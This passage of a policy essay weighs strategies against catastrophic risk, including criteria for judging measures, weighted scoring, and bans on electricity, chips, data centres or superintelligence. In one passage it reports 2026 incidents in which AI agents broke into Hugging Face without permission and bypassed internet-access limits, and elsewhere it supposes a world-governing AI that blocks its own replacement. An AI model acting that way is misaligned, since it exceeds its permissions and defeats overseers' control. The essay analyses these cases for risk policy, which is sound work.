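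Aerosol cooling would reflect sunlight away from the Earth and lower temperatures quickly. But if people suddenly stopped maintaining a thick layer of aerosols and did not resume within a few months, the planet would warm very rapidly. A war or pandemic could cause such an interruption, so the second disaster would arrive when society was least able to cope. It therefore isn't enough to ask whether we can stop a measure, because stopping it may itself cause the damage. Small experiments are much easier to abandon than a thick layer. The Global Priorities Project recommended rules for research on the method but took no position on rules for using it.

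Some measures allow only one attempt. Turchin gives the example of an AI built to govern the world. If it turned out to be hostile, it would prevent anyone from building a replacement. Publicity is also hard to reverse. The Global Priorities Project advises campaigners to consult widely before they start, and warns against alienating the scientists and engineers whose help they will need. It still recommends building attention, which seems reasonable. A measure that is hard to reverse needs more care at the start, but we don't have to reject it automatically.

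Strategies that help against several risks should score higher, but we shouldn't require every strategy to do so. Asteroid deflection does little against any other catastrophe, but it may still be worth having. Such a requirement would also make us reject many good ways of preventing a catastrophe and keep mostly ways of surviving one. Prevention tends to be specific because each risk has its own causes, while resilience tends to be broad because many disasters have similar consequences.

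The last criterion is evidence that the strategy works. Finland has a parliamentary committee for the future, and Wales has a commissioner for future generations. Few countries have tried such institutions, and those that have are unusual, so we can't tell how well the institutions work. They might even do harm, because other departments could decide that the future was no longer their concern. Pandemic exercises have a better record. A smallpox exercise exposed poor preparation in the United States, which helped to persuade the government in 2002 to buy enough vaccine for every citizen.

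Nobody can show that a measure has prevented human extinction, but we can ask for evidence about each step in how it is supposed to work, as Charity Entrepreneurship does in its full reports. For example, we may know that governments act on the results of exercises and that vaccines slow an outbreak, even if we have never seen an engineered pandemic.

### Turchin's framework and the "bad plans"

Most of these criteria appear in some form in a list Turchin published in 2018. He judges a plan first by its chance of success, its collateral risk and its opportunity cost, meaning the chance that it will stop other plans from working. Giving up advanced technology, for instance, would rule out space colonies. He then considers the lives lost in carrying out the plan, the time it takes, its price, its other benefits, and the proof that it is needed and would work. Additionality and reversibility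 are not on the list, although he discusses plans that allow only one attempt.

He sorts the plans themselves into five groups:

- **Plan A** prevents the catastrophe, for example through international control of dangerous technologies.
- **Plan B** helps people survive it, for example in refuges.
- **Plan C** leaves records of humanity for a later civilisation to find.
- **Plan D** contains improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help.
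- **Bad plans** would cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one.

Turchin recommends preparing several plans at once, so that Plan B is ready if Plan A fails. He guesses, without data, that some version of Plan A would have a 10% chance of preventing an otherwise inevitable catastrophe, compared with 1% for Plan B and less than 0.01% for Plan C. He adds that Plan B may sometimes be the better choice, because a submarine refuge costs relatively little and creates no new danger.

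His treatment of moral cost is less satisfactory. He counts the lives lost in carrying out a plan among the factors that affect whether decision makers will adopt it, and suggests converting all these factors into one probability of adoption. This works only if the decision makers care about the victims. A cruel government might adopt a plan that killed a minority it disliked, and those deaths would not lower the plan's probability of adoption. Deaths have to count against a plan even when nobody in power objects, and a hard constraint against deliberate killing ensures that they do.

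Turchin's examples of bad plans are depopulation, deliberately causing small catastrophes to stop technological progress, and Luddism, the rejection of modern technology. A separate class for such ideas is useful because it rules them out before anyone weighs their advantages. But the boundaries of this class are unclear. Turchin lists relinquishing technology as a general approach to prevention, though it resembles Luddism. He puts a totalitarian world government under Plan A but says it may belong with the bad plans, depending on how it comes about.

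We can settle such cases by asking whether a plan would raise the total risk or break a hard constraint. Deliberately causing a small catastrophe would break the constraint against killing, and the catastrophe could easily become a large one. A temporary ban on one dangerous kind of experiment need not raise the total risk or break a hard constraint, so we should keep it for the next stage even if some people call it Luddite.

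### Weighted scores and minimum standards

A *weighted score* combines a strategy's ratings on several criteria into one number. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the ratings, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, the score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* explains why the organisation uses scores like this. Scoring makes researchers ask the same questions about every idea, can include things that are hard to measure, and limits the influence of any one factor. Because ratings only go from 0 to 10, a single enormous number, such as the number of people who might ever live, can't overwhelm everything else as it can in a cost-effectiveness calculation.

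A drastic measure can still win under this limit. Suppose we rate two measures out of 10, with higher ratings always better, so a 0 for cost means a ruinous cost.

| Criterion | Weight | Drastic measure | Moderate measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Cost | 0.15 | 0 | 6 |
| Feasibility | 0.15 | 0 | 6 |
| Side effects | 0.1 | 0 | 7 |
| **Weighted score** | | **6.0** | **4.9** |

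The drastic measure ranks first because its rating for effect outweighs its other ratings, even though it is ruinously expensive, impossible to carry out and as harmful as the scale allows.

We could lower the weight on effect. If the other three weights keep their proportions, the moderate measure wins once the weight on effect falls below about 0.51. But with different ratings, another bad measure could still win. We would also be choosing the weights to get the answer we wanted.

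Another option is to multiply the ratings, with the weights as powers:

S = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

A 0 on any criterion now makes the whole score 0, so the drastic measure loses. But if its three zeros were twos, it would score about 5.3 and beat the moderate measure's 4.8. Multiplication makes it harder for one strength to compensate for several weaknesses, but doesn't prevent it.

A minimum rating on each criterion acts as a hard constraint. If the minimum is 3, the drastic measure fails on three criteria and the moderate one passes on all of them, regardless of how the criteria are weighted.

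Minimums have their own disadvantages. If the minimum rating is 3.0, a strategy rated 2.9 fails, though the difference may come from a few minutes of guesswork. Too many minimums also leave few strategies to choose from. If 80% of strategies met each of nine independent minimums, only about 13% would meet them all. If each minimum wrongly excluded 5% of the good strategies, together they would exclude about 37% of them.

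It is therefore better to set minimums only where there is a real limit. The spending ceiling limits cost, and collateral risk needs a limit because a strategy that raises the total risk defeats its purpose. A strategy also has no effect to score if it can't work in time or adds nothing to what is already happening. Breadth, reversibility and the strength of the evidence are usually matters of degree, so they belong in the score. We should look more closely at any strategy that falls just below a minimum before rejecting it.

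Charity Entrepreneurship combines the two methods in its general process. An idea must first be substantially better than a fixed standard. For global health policy, this means at least five times as cost-effective as the charities the evaluator GiveWell rates most highly. The organisation then looks for few ways to fail, variety among the chosen ideas and good evidence. The highest expected value is its last priority, so a very high estimate doesn't make up for failing an earlier test.

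Scores can also contain hidden weights. Suppose that ratings for effect range widely, while nearly all those for feasibility are 4 or 5. Even with equal weights, effect will decide almost every comparison. Charity Entrepreneurship corrects for this with a *z-score*, which measures how far a rating is from the average:

z = (rating − average rating) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread. For example, let the average be 6 for effect and 4.5 for feasibility, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An idea with ratings of 8 and 4 beats one with ratings of 5 and 5 if we simply add them, by 12 to 10. With z-scores, the first idea gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gets −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the second wins. This is an improvement if the raters were merely reluctant to use the whole scale. But if the ideas really are almost equally feasible, z-scores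 exaggerate a trivial difference.

Charity Entrepreneurship gives weighted scores only a quarter to a half of the influence on its final decisions. The flaw it ranks first is that few others use such scores so formally, which may mean there is a good reason not to. It also warns that fixed questions and weights fit some ideas poorly, and that numbers can make a subjective judgement look like a measurement.

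### Does feasibility freeze present politics?

Feasibility is the most disputable criterion because it depends on what other people are willing to do, which can change. If analysts leave out every measure that governments would refuse today, governments may never hear a serious case for those measures and so keep refusing them. The criterion can also reward the countries that create the danger, since their refusal often makes a measure infeasible.

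The Global Priorities Project considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly create a significant risk of human extinction. The International Criminal Court can punish crimes against humanity only after somebody has committed them against an identifiable group, which would be too late. Changing this would require amending the court's founding treaty, which several important countries have not ratified. Even if the amendment passed, it might not affect the people taking the greatest risks. The team therefore did not "currently recommend" the idea.

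The objection has some historical support. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but governments did not set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change until 1988 or reach the Paris Agreement until 2015. An analyst in 1960 could have said correctly that no global agreement was possible at the time, but would have been wrong to conclude that nobody should prepare for one. Politics sometimes changes faster, as with the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered the damage, and nearly every country has ratified it even though no central body enforces it.

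But many proposals stay stuck. The United Nations considered appointing a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013, and the effort had stalled by the time the Global Priorities Project wrote its report. Public opinion often shifts only after a terrible event, and extinction may leave no survivors to learn from it. Someone with a limited budget can't assume others will change their minds in time.

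One way to deal with this is to estimate how much a campaign would change the chance of adoption, instead of asking whether a measure is feasible:

value of campaigning = (chance of adoption with the campaign − chance without it) × benefit if adopted

A Charity Entrepreneurship staff member, writing from experience of policy work, thinks that raising a measure's chance of being adopted from 15% to 40% is about as easy as raising it from 1% to 5%. The first increase is 25 percentage points and the second is 4, so an unpopular measure would need to do more than six times as much good to be equally worth campaigning for. This is a severe disadvantage, but a few unpopular measures might overcome it, and a simple rule against unpopular measures would exclude those too.

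The best reply to the objection is to treat judgments of feasibility as temporary. Analysts should record the date, the obstacles and what would lead them to reconsider. For the proposed crime, the entry might read: "Not feasible in 2017, because major powers have not ratified the treaty. Reconsider if they do, or if the UN General Assembly passes a resolution on extinction risk." The Global Priorities Project rejected the proposed crime but kept such a resolution as one way to build attention, and the resolution could help to revive the proposal.

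It is safer to keep one list of measures that people will not accept today, with a date for the next review, and a separate list of measures that break a hard moral limit. An unpopular measure may become acceptable when voters or governments change their minds, but majority support would not make it acceptable to kill innocent people. If analysts record both kinds simply as "unacceptable", a later reader won't know which verdicts to review.

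## Why a ban on all electrical devices fails, and how narrower bans compare

No AI system can run without electricity, so a worldwide ban on electrical devices would block every route to an AI catastrophe if it held. A company could not build a system that escaped its control, a government could not build one to fight its rivals, and a terrorist could not ask one for help with a weapon. Regulators would not have to decide which designs are dangerous or how much computing power is too much. Better algorithms would not help anyone get round the ban, because mechanical calculators are far too slow to run them. The ban might also reduce other risks, such as engineered viruses, which would be much harder to make in a laboratory with no freezers or centrifuges.

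An advantage of banning all electrical devices is that every narrower restriction leaves some way of building dangerous AI. The case against the ban has to rest on its other effects, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether a less harmful measure would achieve as much.

### What the world would lose

Electricity made up 21% of the energy that final users consumed in 2025, according to *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That share understates our dependence, because people also need electricity to use much of the other energy. Filling station pumps, gas boiler controls and the spark plugs in petrol engines all use it. *No Place to Hide?* notes that almost all infrastructure and industrial production relies on electricity.

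Food is the most serious problem. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how much harvests would fall if the world suddenly lost its electrical grids and the industry that depends on them. They modelled how yields of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans depend on fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, using maps of where farmers grow these crops and how much of each input they use. They then removed the inputs from the model. In the first year, while farmers could still ration existing stocks, yields fell by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the fall was 35–48%. Some regions could lose up to 75%, though most African countries would lose much less.

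The true losses might be larger, because the model leaves out improved crop varieties. But a planned ban could do less damage than a sudden disaster. A government that phased it in over 30 years could breed draught animals and build steam engines, and people could eat some of the corn and soybeans that now go to livestock. Somebody would still have to get the food to cities and keep it from spoiling. When humanity last lived entirely without electrical devices, around 1750, there were about a tenth as many people to feed as there are now.

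Blackouts give some idea of how a ban would affect health. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain by the end of the second day afterwards, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, but its range included zero. After the 2003 blackout in New York City, deaths rose by about 90, or 28%. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including broken lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

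We can't estimate the effect of a permanent ban by multiplying these figures by its length. Over the whole week after the Iberian blackout, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths, perhaps because some very frail people had died only a few days early. But hospitals in a blackout can use generators until the power comes back, whereas the ban would outlaw generators and the power would never return. Substitutes for electricity can also be deadly. Four of the eight deaths that officials attributed to the Iberian blackout involved hazards such as fires and carbon monoxide poisoning, which become more common when people improvise light, heat and power.

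It would be very hard to estimate how many people a permanent ban would kill, but we can calculate how many deaths would cancel its benefit. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe, k the share of humanity it would kill, and d the share that the ban would kill. If the ban removes the whole risk, it costs more lives among people now alive than it saves when

d > p × k

Shulman and Thornley used a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. With a population of 8 billion and exactly 5 billion deaths, the ban would do more harm than good if it killed more than 500 million people, or 6.25% of humanity. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the threshold would be 800 million deaths.

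This calculation may not persuade someone who thinks AI has a 95% chance of killing us all. They could accept a ban that killed half of humanity, at least if no other measure would work. A hard constraint against deliberate killing might still rule out the ban, but supporters could reply that the deaths would be a side effect. To convince them, we need arguments that don't depend on the size of the AI risk.

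One such argument is that the ban would itself be a global catastrophe. Moersdorf and colleagues study the worldwide loss of electricity because it is a global catastrophic risk. A government therefore could not use the ban to keep the probability of global catastrophe below 5%. The ban could meet that target only if the target covered extinction alone.

Even then, we would have to subtract the risk that the ban adds. Astronomers could not track asteroids with modern telescopes, and doctors could not keep many vaccines cold. Ventilation systems and germicidal lamps, which help against any respiratory virus, would stop working. Researchers have proposed ways to make food if dust or soot blocked the sun, such as growing protein on natural gas, but Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most of these also need industry.

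### Who would enforce it

A simple generator can be made from a magnet and copper wire, so police would have to control ordinary materials in every home and workshop. Bostrom's imagined ban on the ingredients of a home-made bomb led to informers and executions, and the electrical ban would cover far more objects. It would also take away the police's radios, cameras and computers. Governments could exempt these devices, but then the state would keep some of the most capable electronics in the world.

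A country that secretly kept its electricity would gain a large advantage over its neighbours. *Will AI be banned*, a post on the programmers' website DEV, argues that under a ban on computing, every faction would do best to develop computers in secret. A faction that did so would get ahead if the others obeyed the ban, and could defend itself if they cheated. This is only a blogger's argument, but it applies even more strongly to electricity, which also makes radar, modern factories and better medicine possible.

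Fear of extinction would do little to discourage governments from cheating on a ban on all electrical devices. A government that believed superintelligence would kill its own people might not want to build one in secret, but any government would see good reason to keep its refrigerators and no danger in doing so.

The measures closest to a total ban that policy analysts have studied seriously are for emergencies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines responses to a hostile AI that has already spread around the world, including shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics over a large area. Moersdorf and colleagues report that one such explosion could affect the entire contiguous United States, and that large replacement transformers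 take 12 to 24 months to make.

Even a measure as destructive as an electromagnetic pulse, unlike a permanent ban, would do its damage only if the emergency happened. If the emergency had a 1% chance of happening, the expected damage would be a hundredth of what it would be if the emergency were certain. A permanent ban would therefore have to achieve much more to justify the damage it does. This doesn't show that an electromagnetic pulse would stop a rogue AI, or that anyone should prepare to use one.

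### Most of what it bans has no part in AI risk

The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres used 485 of these, or about 1.7%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Much of that use was unrelated to AI. Enlit World, a trade publication, reports the IEA's projection that AI-focused data centres will triple their consumption to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030. This implies that they used about 155 in 2025, or roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity.

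Energy use is only a rough guide to danger, since a small computer might do more harm than a large one. But water pumps, lamps, ovens and washing machines cannot run a dangerous AI. A ban on powerful computers would allow these devices and still remove the machines that could run such an AI.

The narrower ban would probably be easier to enforce than the electrical ban, because advanced chips come from a few very complicated factories, while almost anyone can generate a little electricity. Defenders of the wider ban could object that a society with electricity can always build computers in secret, but that would favor their ban only if it were as easy to enforce. The narrower ban would also require people to give up far less. Since it is better on both counts, we can reject the electrical ban whether the risk from AI is 1% or 95%.

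### Limiting every computer to 1985 levels

Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, proposes something close to this narrower ban. His rough calculations suggest that a computer with 64 kibibytes (KiB) of storage definitely could not run an AI that could make itself independent of humans, and that one with 2 mebibytes (2,048 KiB) very probably could not. He would allow ordinary people a stand-alone machine with 512 KiB of memory and two 720 KiB floppy disks, a total of 1,952 KiB, which is just under the second limit. Researchers who accepted a licence could use more powerful machines, but not for AI.

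The limit would block the first step of the chain, since nobody would have enough computing power to make or run a dangerous system. To enforce it, Cogliati would shut down the factories that make modern chips. If factories could only etch features of 10 micrometres or more, any computer above the limit would at least be expensive.

People would lose much less under this ban than under a ban on electricity, because people in 1985 had refrigerators, antibiotics and tractors. The losses would still be enormous, including smartphones, modern medical scanners, most of the internet and much of today's scientific research. Banks, airlines and power grids would have to rebuild their systems around far weaker machines. Cogliati says he would gladly give up his own computer in return for a world without existential risks, although the replacement would have only about 1/49,000 as much memory.

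Billions of people already own computers above the limit, and many would hide them. People might also connect many small machines to make a large one, which is presumably why Cogliati wants the machines to stand alone or use only very slow modems. He admits the plan would be very hard to achieve. The only supporter he mentions is a friend or acquaintance who is not a computer scientist and whose answer surprised him.

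The limit is strict because it is uncertain how much storage human-level AI requires. Cogliati's upper bound is a simulation of a whole human brain, which he estimates would need about a petabyte. This is nearly 500 million times his 2-mebibyte limit, and the true threshold could be anywhere in between. The benefits of better research on that threshold might therefore far exceed its cost, because each increase in the safe limit would let people have some of their computers back.

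### Capping AI chips and banning research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks governments can halt AI development without restricting ordinary computers. Two of its members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, outlines a halt as a first draft for experts to criticise.

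Under the halt, governments would stop the production of advanced AI chips, monitor the existing ones, and ban research on better algorithms. Another page of the supplement, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, suggests that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored NVIDIA H100 chips. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect hardly any private individuals.

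The supplement gives reasons to think that inspectors could find the large data centres. The most advanced AI systems need more than 100,000 chips, each of which uses about as much power as an average American home. Satellites can usually identify the buildings by their heat and their large transmission lines. A government could hide a data centre inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but the supplement estimates that 200,000 chips would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day. According to the supplement, rebuilding the chip supply chain in secret would probably take even an advanced country more than ten years.

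Research is much harder to inspect than a building. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people have the skills to make major improvements to AI algorithms. Most of them would probably obey a law against such research, and governments could pay them to do other work, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But the world has tens of millions of software engineers, and some of them might learn those skills. Even if nobody trained another model, people could study existing ones for ideas about more efficient algorithms.

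Some invented figures show why the cap needs the research ban. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms halve this number every year. Eight chips would be enough after about 13.6 years, because

log₂(100,000 ÷ 8) ≈ 13.6

If a research ban slowed progress to one halving every four years, the cap would last about 54 years. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it affected ordinary computers, and would end up close to Cogliati's proposal.

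The cap itself would be a small burden on ordinary people, but the halt as a whole would cause large losses that could last for decades. Companies would lose most of the value of their data centres, and everyone would lose whatever better AI would have contributed to medicine and science. Many scientists would also lose the freedom to study and publish what they liked.

The supplement defends a strict cap on the grounds that a limit set too low would keep a few people from finishing some interesting projects, while one set too high would lead to everyone's death. This is persuasive for a cap of eight chips instead of 80, since so few people would lose anything, but the same reasoning also supports ever lower limits. One chip is safer than eight, a 1985 computer is safer than one chip, and no electricity is safer still. To justify stopping at eight, we have to compare each further reduction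 in risk with what people would lose by it.

### Moratoria on new data centres

A government can limit computing power without an international agreement by refusing to allow new data centres. According to the IEA, data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but have a much larger effect on the areas around them. A moratorium can therefore attract support from people who worry about their electricity supply, even if they have never thought about extinction.

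ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence but opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies could evade such a ban by improving their algorithms, making better use of the data centres they already have, or building new ones abroad. American data centres used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, so more than half of the industry was already outside the country.

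Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to show how quickly AI training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Better chips probably account for part of this almost 600-fold fall. If the fall continued, a fixed stock of data centres could train increasingly powerful systems.

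Leahy and Alfour also call the moratorium unilateral disarmament, because the United States would give up economic and military advantages without any guarantee that China would follow. This is a fair criticism of a permanent ban in one country, but a temporary moratorium could still slow construction while governments negotiated, and it would be easier to reverse than most treaties. Local moratoria, however, will mostly move data centres to places without one, which hardly changes the total risk and wastes the money spent on moving.

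### Prohibiting superintelligence alone

ControlAI would instead prohibit superintelligence everywhere and allow most other AI. Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as AI powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity. They distinguish it from its *precursors*, such as chips and current AI models, which have many other uses. They would welcome a unilateral ban on superintelligence, but for precursors they want international agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first.

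The prohibition would block only the last step in development, creating a system that nobody could control. In principle, society could keep nearly all the benefits of weaker AI. The main drawbacks would be inspections and the penalties for countries that cheat. Leahy and Alfour mention export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes, and say that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. If enforcement led to military strikes on data centres, the agreement could cause a war between nuclear powers. An assessment of the prohibition should include that risk even if its probability is low.

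The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins. A developer could sincerely believe that its next model would be safe and discover the mistake only after training it. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concludes that because we don't know the critical thresholds, preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development. ControlAI disagrees about current systems but also wants to regulate and monitor precursors, so the two proposals are closer than their names suggest. Leaving a wider safety margin below the unknown threshold means prohibiting more useful AI.

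Such a ban would need strong public support, and Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* discusses how that might arise. Other philosophers have suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them as warnings, but Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is ethical, and the first serious accident might come too late. They would rather build a movement among workers who lose their jobs to AI. They suggest campaigners might support faster automation at first, because gradual job losses would provoke less anger.

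This plan carries large risks of its own. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could help authoritarian parties, increase international tension and leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. Unions could campaign for a prohibition without anyone deliberately making job losses worse, which would avoid the plan's most objectionable feature.

### Pauses by developers in 2026

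Developers can also stop work voluntarily, as several did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

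These pauses delayed one company's progress long enough to fix particular faults. They did little harm to society because the public kept its existing AI systems. But they depended entirely on the companies, which can change their minds. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

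A company's lead limits how much a pause can achieve. If the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months, the rival builds the dangerous system only three months later than the leader would have. The other three months of the pause achieve nothing unless the rival also pauses or uses the leader's safety research.

By October 2026, some developers wanted a wider slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). President Trump took the opposite view and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). On the same day, he and six technology companies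 signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries also agreed in September to hold talks about advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Agreeing to talks falls far short of agreeing to a prohibition with inspectors, but anyone who rejects such a treaty as infeasible should record the date of that judgement and review it after the talks.

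### What each wider ban adds

The right comparison for a drastic ban is the next narrower measure, because we could choose that instead. Supporters of a drastic ban often compare it with doing nothing. The figures below are invented. In them, each wider ban includes the narrower ones, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% without any of these bans. The table leaves out single-country data-centre moratoria, which don't fit neatly into this order.

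| Measure | Remaining risk | Total cost (units) | Average cost per point of risk removed | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses by developers | 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | 5% | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Chip cap and research ban | 2.5% | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| 1985 limit on all computers | 2% | 1,000 | 125 | 1,940 |
| Ban on all electrical devices | 2% | 20,000 | 2,500 | No extra reduction |

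Suppose that we are willing to spend at most 200 units per point. The chip cap and research ban would remove 7.5 of the 8 points that the 1985 limit would remove. Moving from those two measures to the 1985 limit would cost another 970 units and remove only another half point. That is 1,940 units per point, almost ten times our ceiling, even though the 1985 limit's average cost is only 125 units per point.

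The ranking of the middle measures could easily change. If researchers discovered how to train a dangerous system on a few ordinary computers, the chip cap would remove much less of the risk, and the 1985 limit might become worth considering. If the superintelligence prohibition could not be enforced without a research ban, we would have to judge the two together. No plausible change of this kind would make the electrical ban worth considering, because refrigerators and water pumps would still not contribute to the danger.

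### Is a halt worth its cost?

MIRI argues that a halt is worth its drawbacks because the alternatives are much worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, then use them. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In *Light-Touch*, governments leave companies mostly free, as they do now. In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries slow each other down by threatening to damage rival projects.

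| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The last column shows the risk that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. Barnett and Scher do not rate the halt "low" here, which is sensible, since a body powerful enough to stop AI worldwide could abuse its power. They also say a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. The ratings are their judgements of each scenario, assuming it happens. They therefore do not cover a halt that fails halfway, which could leave the most secretive developers ahead.

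Their strongest suggestion is to build the off switch before deciding whether to use it. People who doubt that AI will escape human control may still want governments to be able to stop a system that helps terrorists. Building the switch would cost much less than halting AI, because companies could keep working until it was used. It could also lapse if nobody maintains it. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement warns that building the switch gets harder as chips spread and algorithms improve, and that later plans would restrict personal freedom more.

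*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the view of AI that motivates calls for a halt. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Electric motors hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. According to the essay, AI will likely spread through the economy in a similar way, leaving people time to adapt and keep control.

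It therefore recommends resilience, which here includes responding to harm early as well as recovering from it. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reports of harmful incidents and better defences against cyberattacks. These measures would be useful even if the most serious fears about AI are wrong. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be at the centre of national AI strategy.

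The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues that restrictions can make us less safe. The knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. If only a few companies could build advanced AI, many products would rely on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of them. Few outsiders would have the access they need for safety research. Society might also neglect its other defences and be unprepared when somebody stole or leaked a model.

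The objection about giving a few companies a permanent advantage in building more powerful models applies more to licences and export controls than to a worldwide halt, which would stop every company from building them. The objections about enforcement and neglected defences still apply to a halt.

The essay also objects to the arithmetic, because estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary enormously without a record of similar events or a reliable model to base them on. It adds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify a halt with a single probability. Suppose someone would accept the costs of a halt if it lowered the risk by at least 10 percentage points, but not otherwise. If they put the risk at 1%, they must reject the halt, since nothing could lower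 the risk by that much, but if they put it at 90%, they should support the halt even if it had only a one-in-eight chance of working.

We can make some comparisons despite this uncertainty. We did not need a probability to reject the electrical ban, and we don't need one to prefer a chip cap that affects a few thousand organisations to a limit on every computer in the world. We do need one to choose between a halt and resilience, because resilience may be useless against the danger that worries MIRI, a system that could defeat even improved cyber defences. The essay calls the usual idea of such a system incoherent, but also says that its predictions are uncertain.

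The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without permission, which suggests that developers can lose control of their systems sooner than the essay's comparison with electricity implies. OpenAI then contained the agents and changed its training, much as a supporter of resilience would hope. Evidence that developers could no longer contain such incidents would greatly strengthen the case for a halt.

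Both sides could accept some measures now. The essay supports transparency, more technical expertise in government and closer international cooperation, all of which an off switch would need. The two sides disagree most about releasing powerful models for anyone to download. The essay cautiously favors doing so to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, though it acknowledges that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Unlike most AI policies, a release cannot be reversed once thousands of people have copied the model, even if it proves to be a mistake.

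## Choosing a set of strategies that work together

Governments can pursue several strategies at once, such as building an off switch for AI while improving their defences against pandemics, so they usually have to choose between sets of strategies rather than single ones. The best set may leave out some of the best single strategies, because two measures might block the same step towards a catastrophe, in which case the second adds little. Other measures work only as a pair, or rule each other out.

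### A selection from five strategies

Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of risk A, a 4% chance of risk B and a 1% chance of risk C, and five strategies affect these risks. These figures are invented. For simplicity, we add the risks together for a total of 15%.

| Strategy | Cost (units) | Effect | Total risk left if used alone | Points removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | Multiplies A by 0.7 | 12.0% | 3.0 |
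| S2 | 3 | Multiplies A by 0.4 | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| S3 | 2 | Multiplies A by 0.9 and B by 0.5 | 12.0% | 1.5 |
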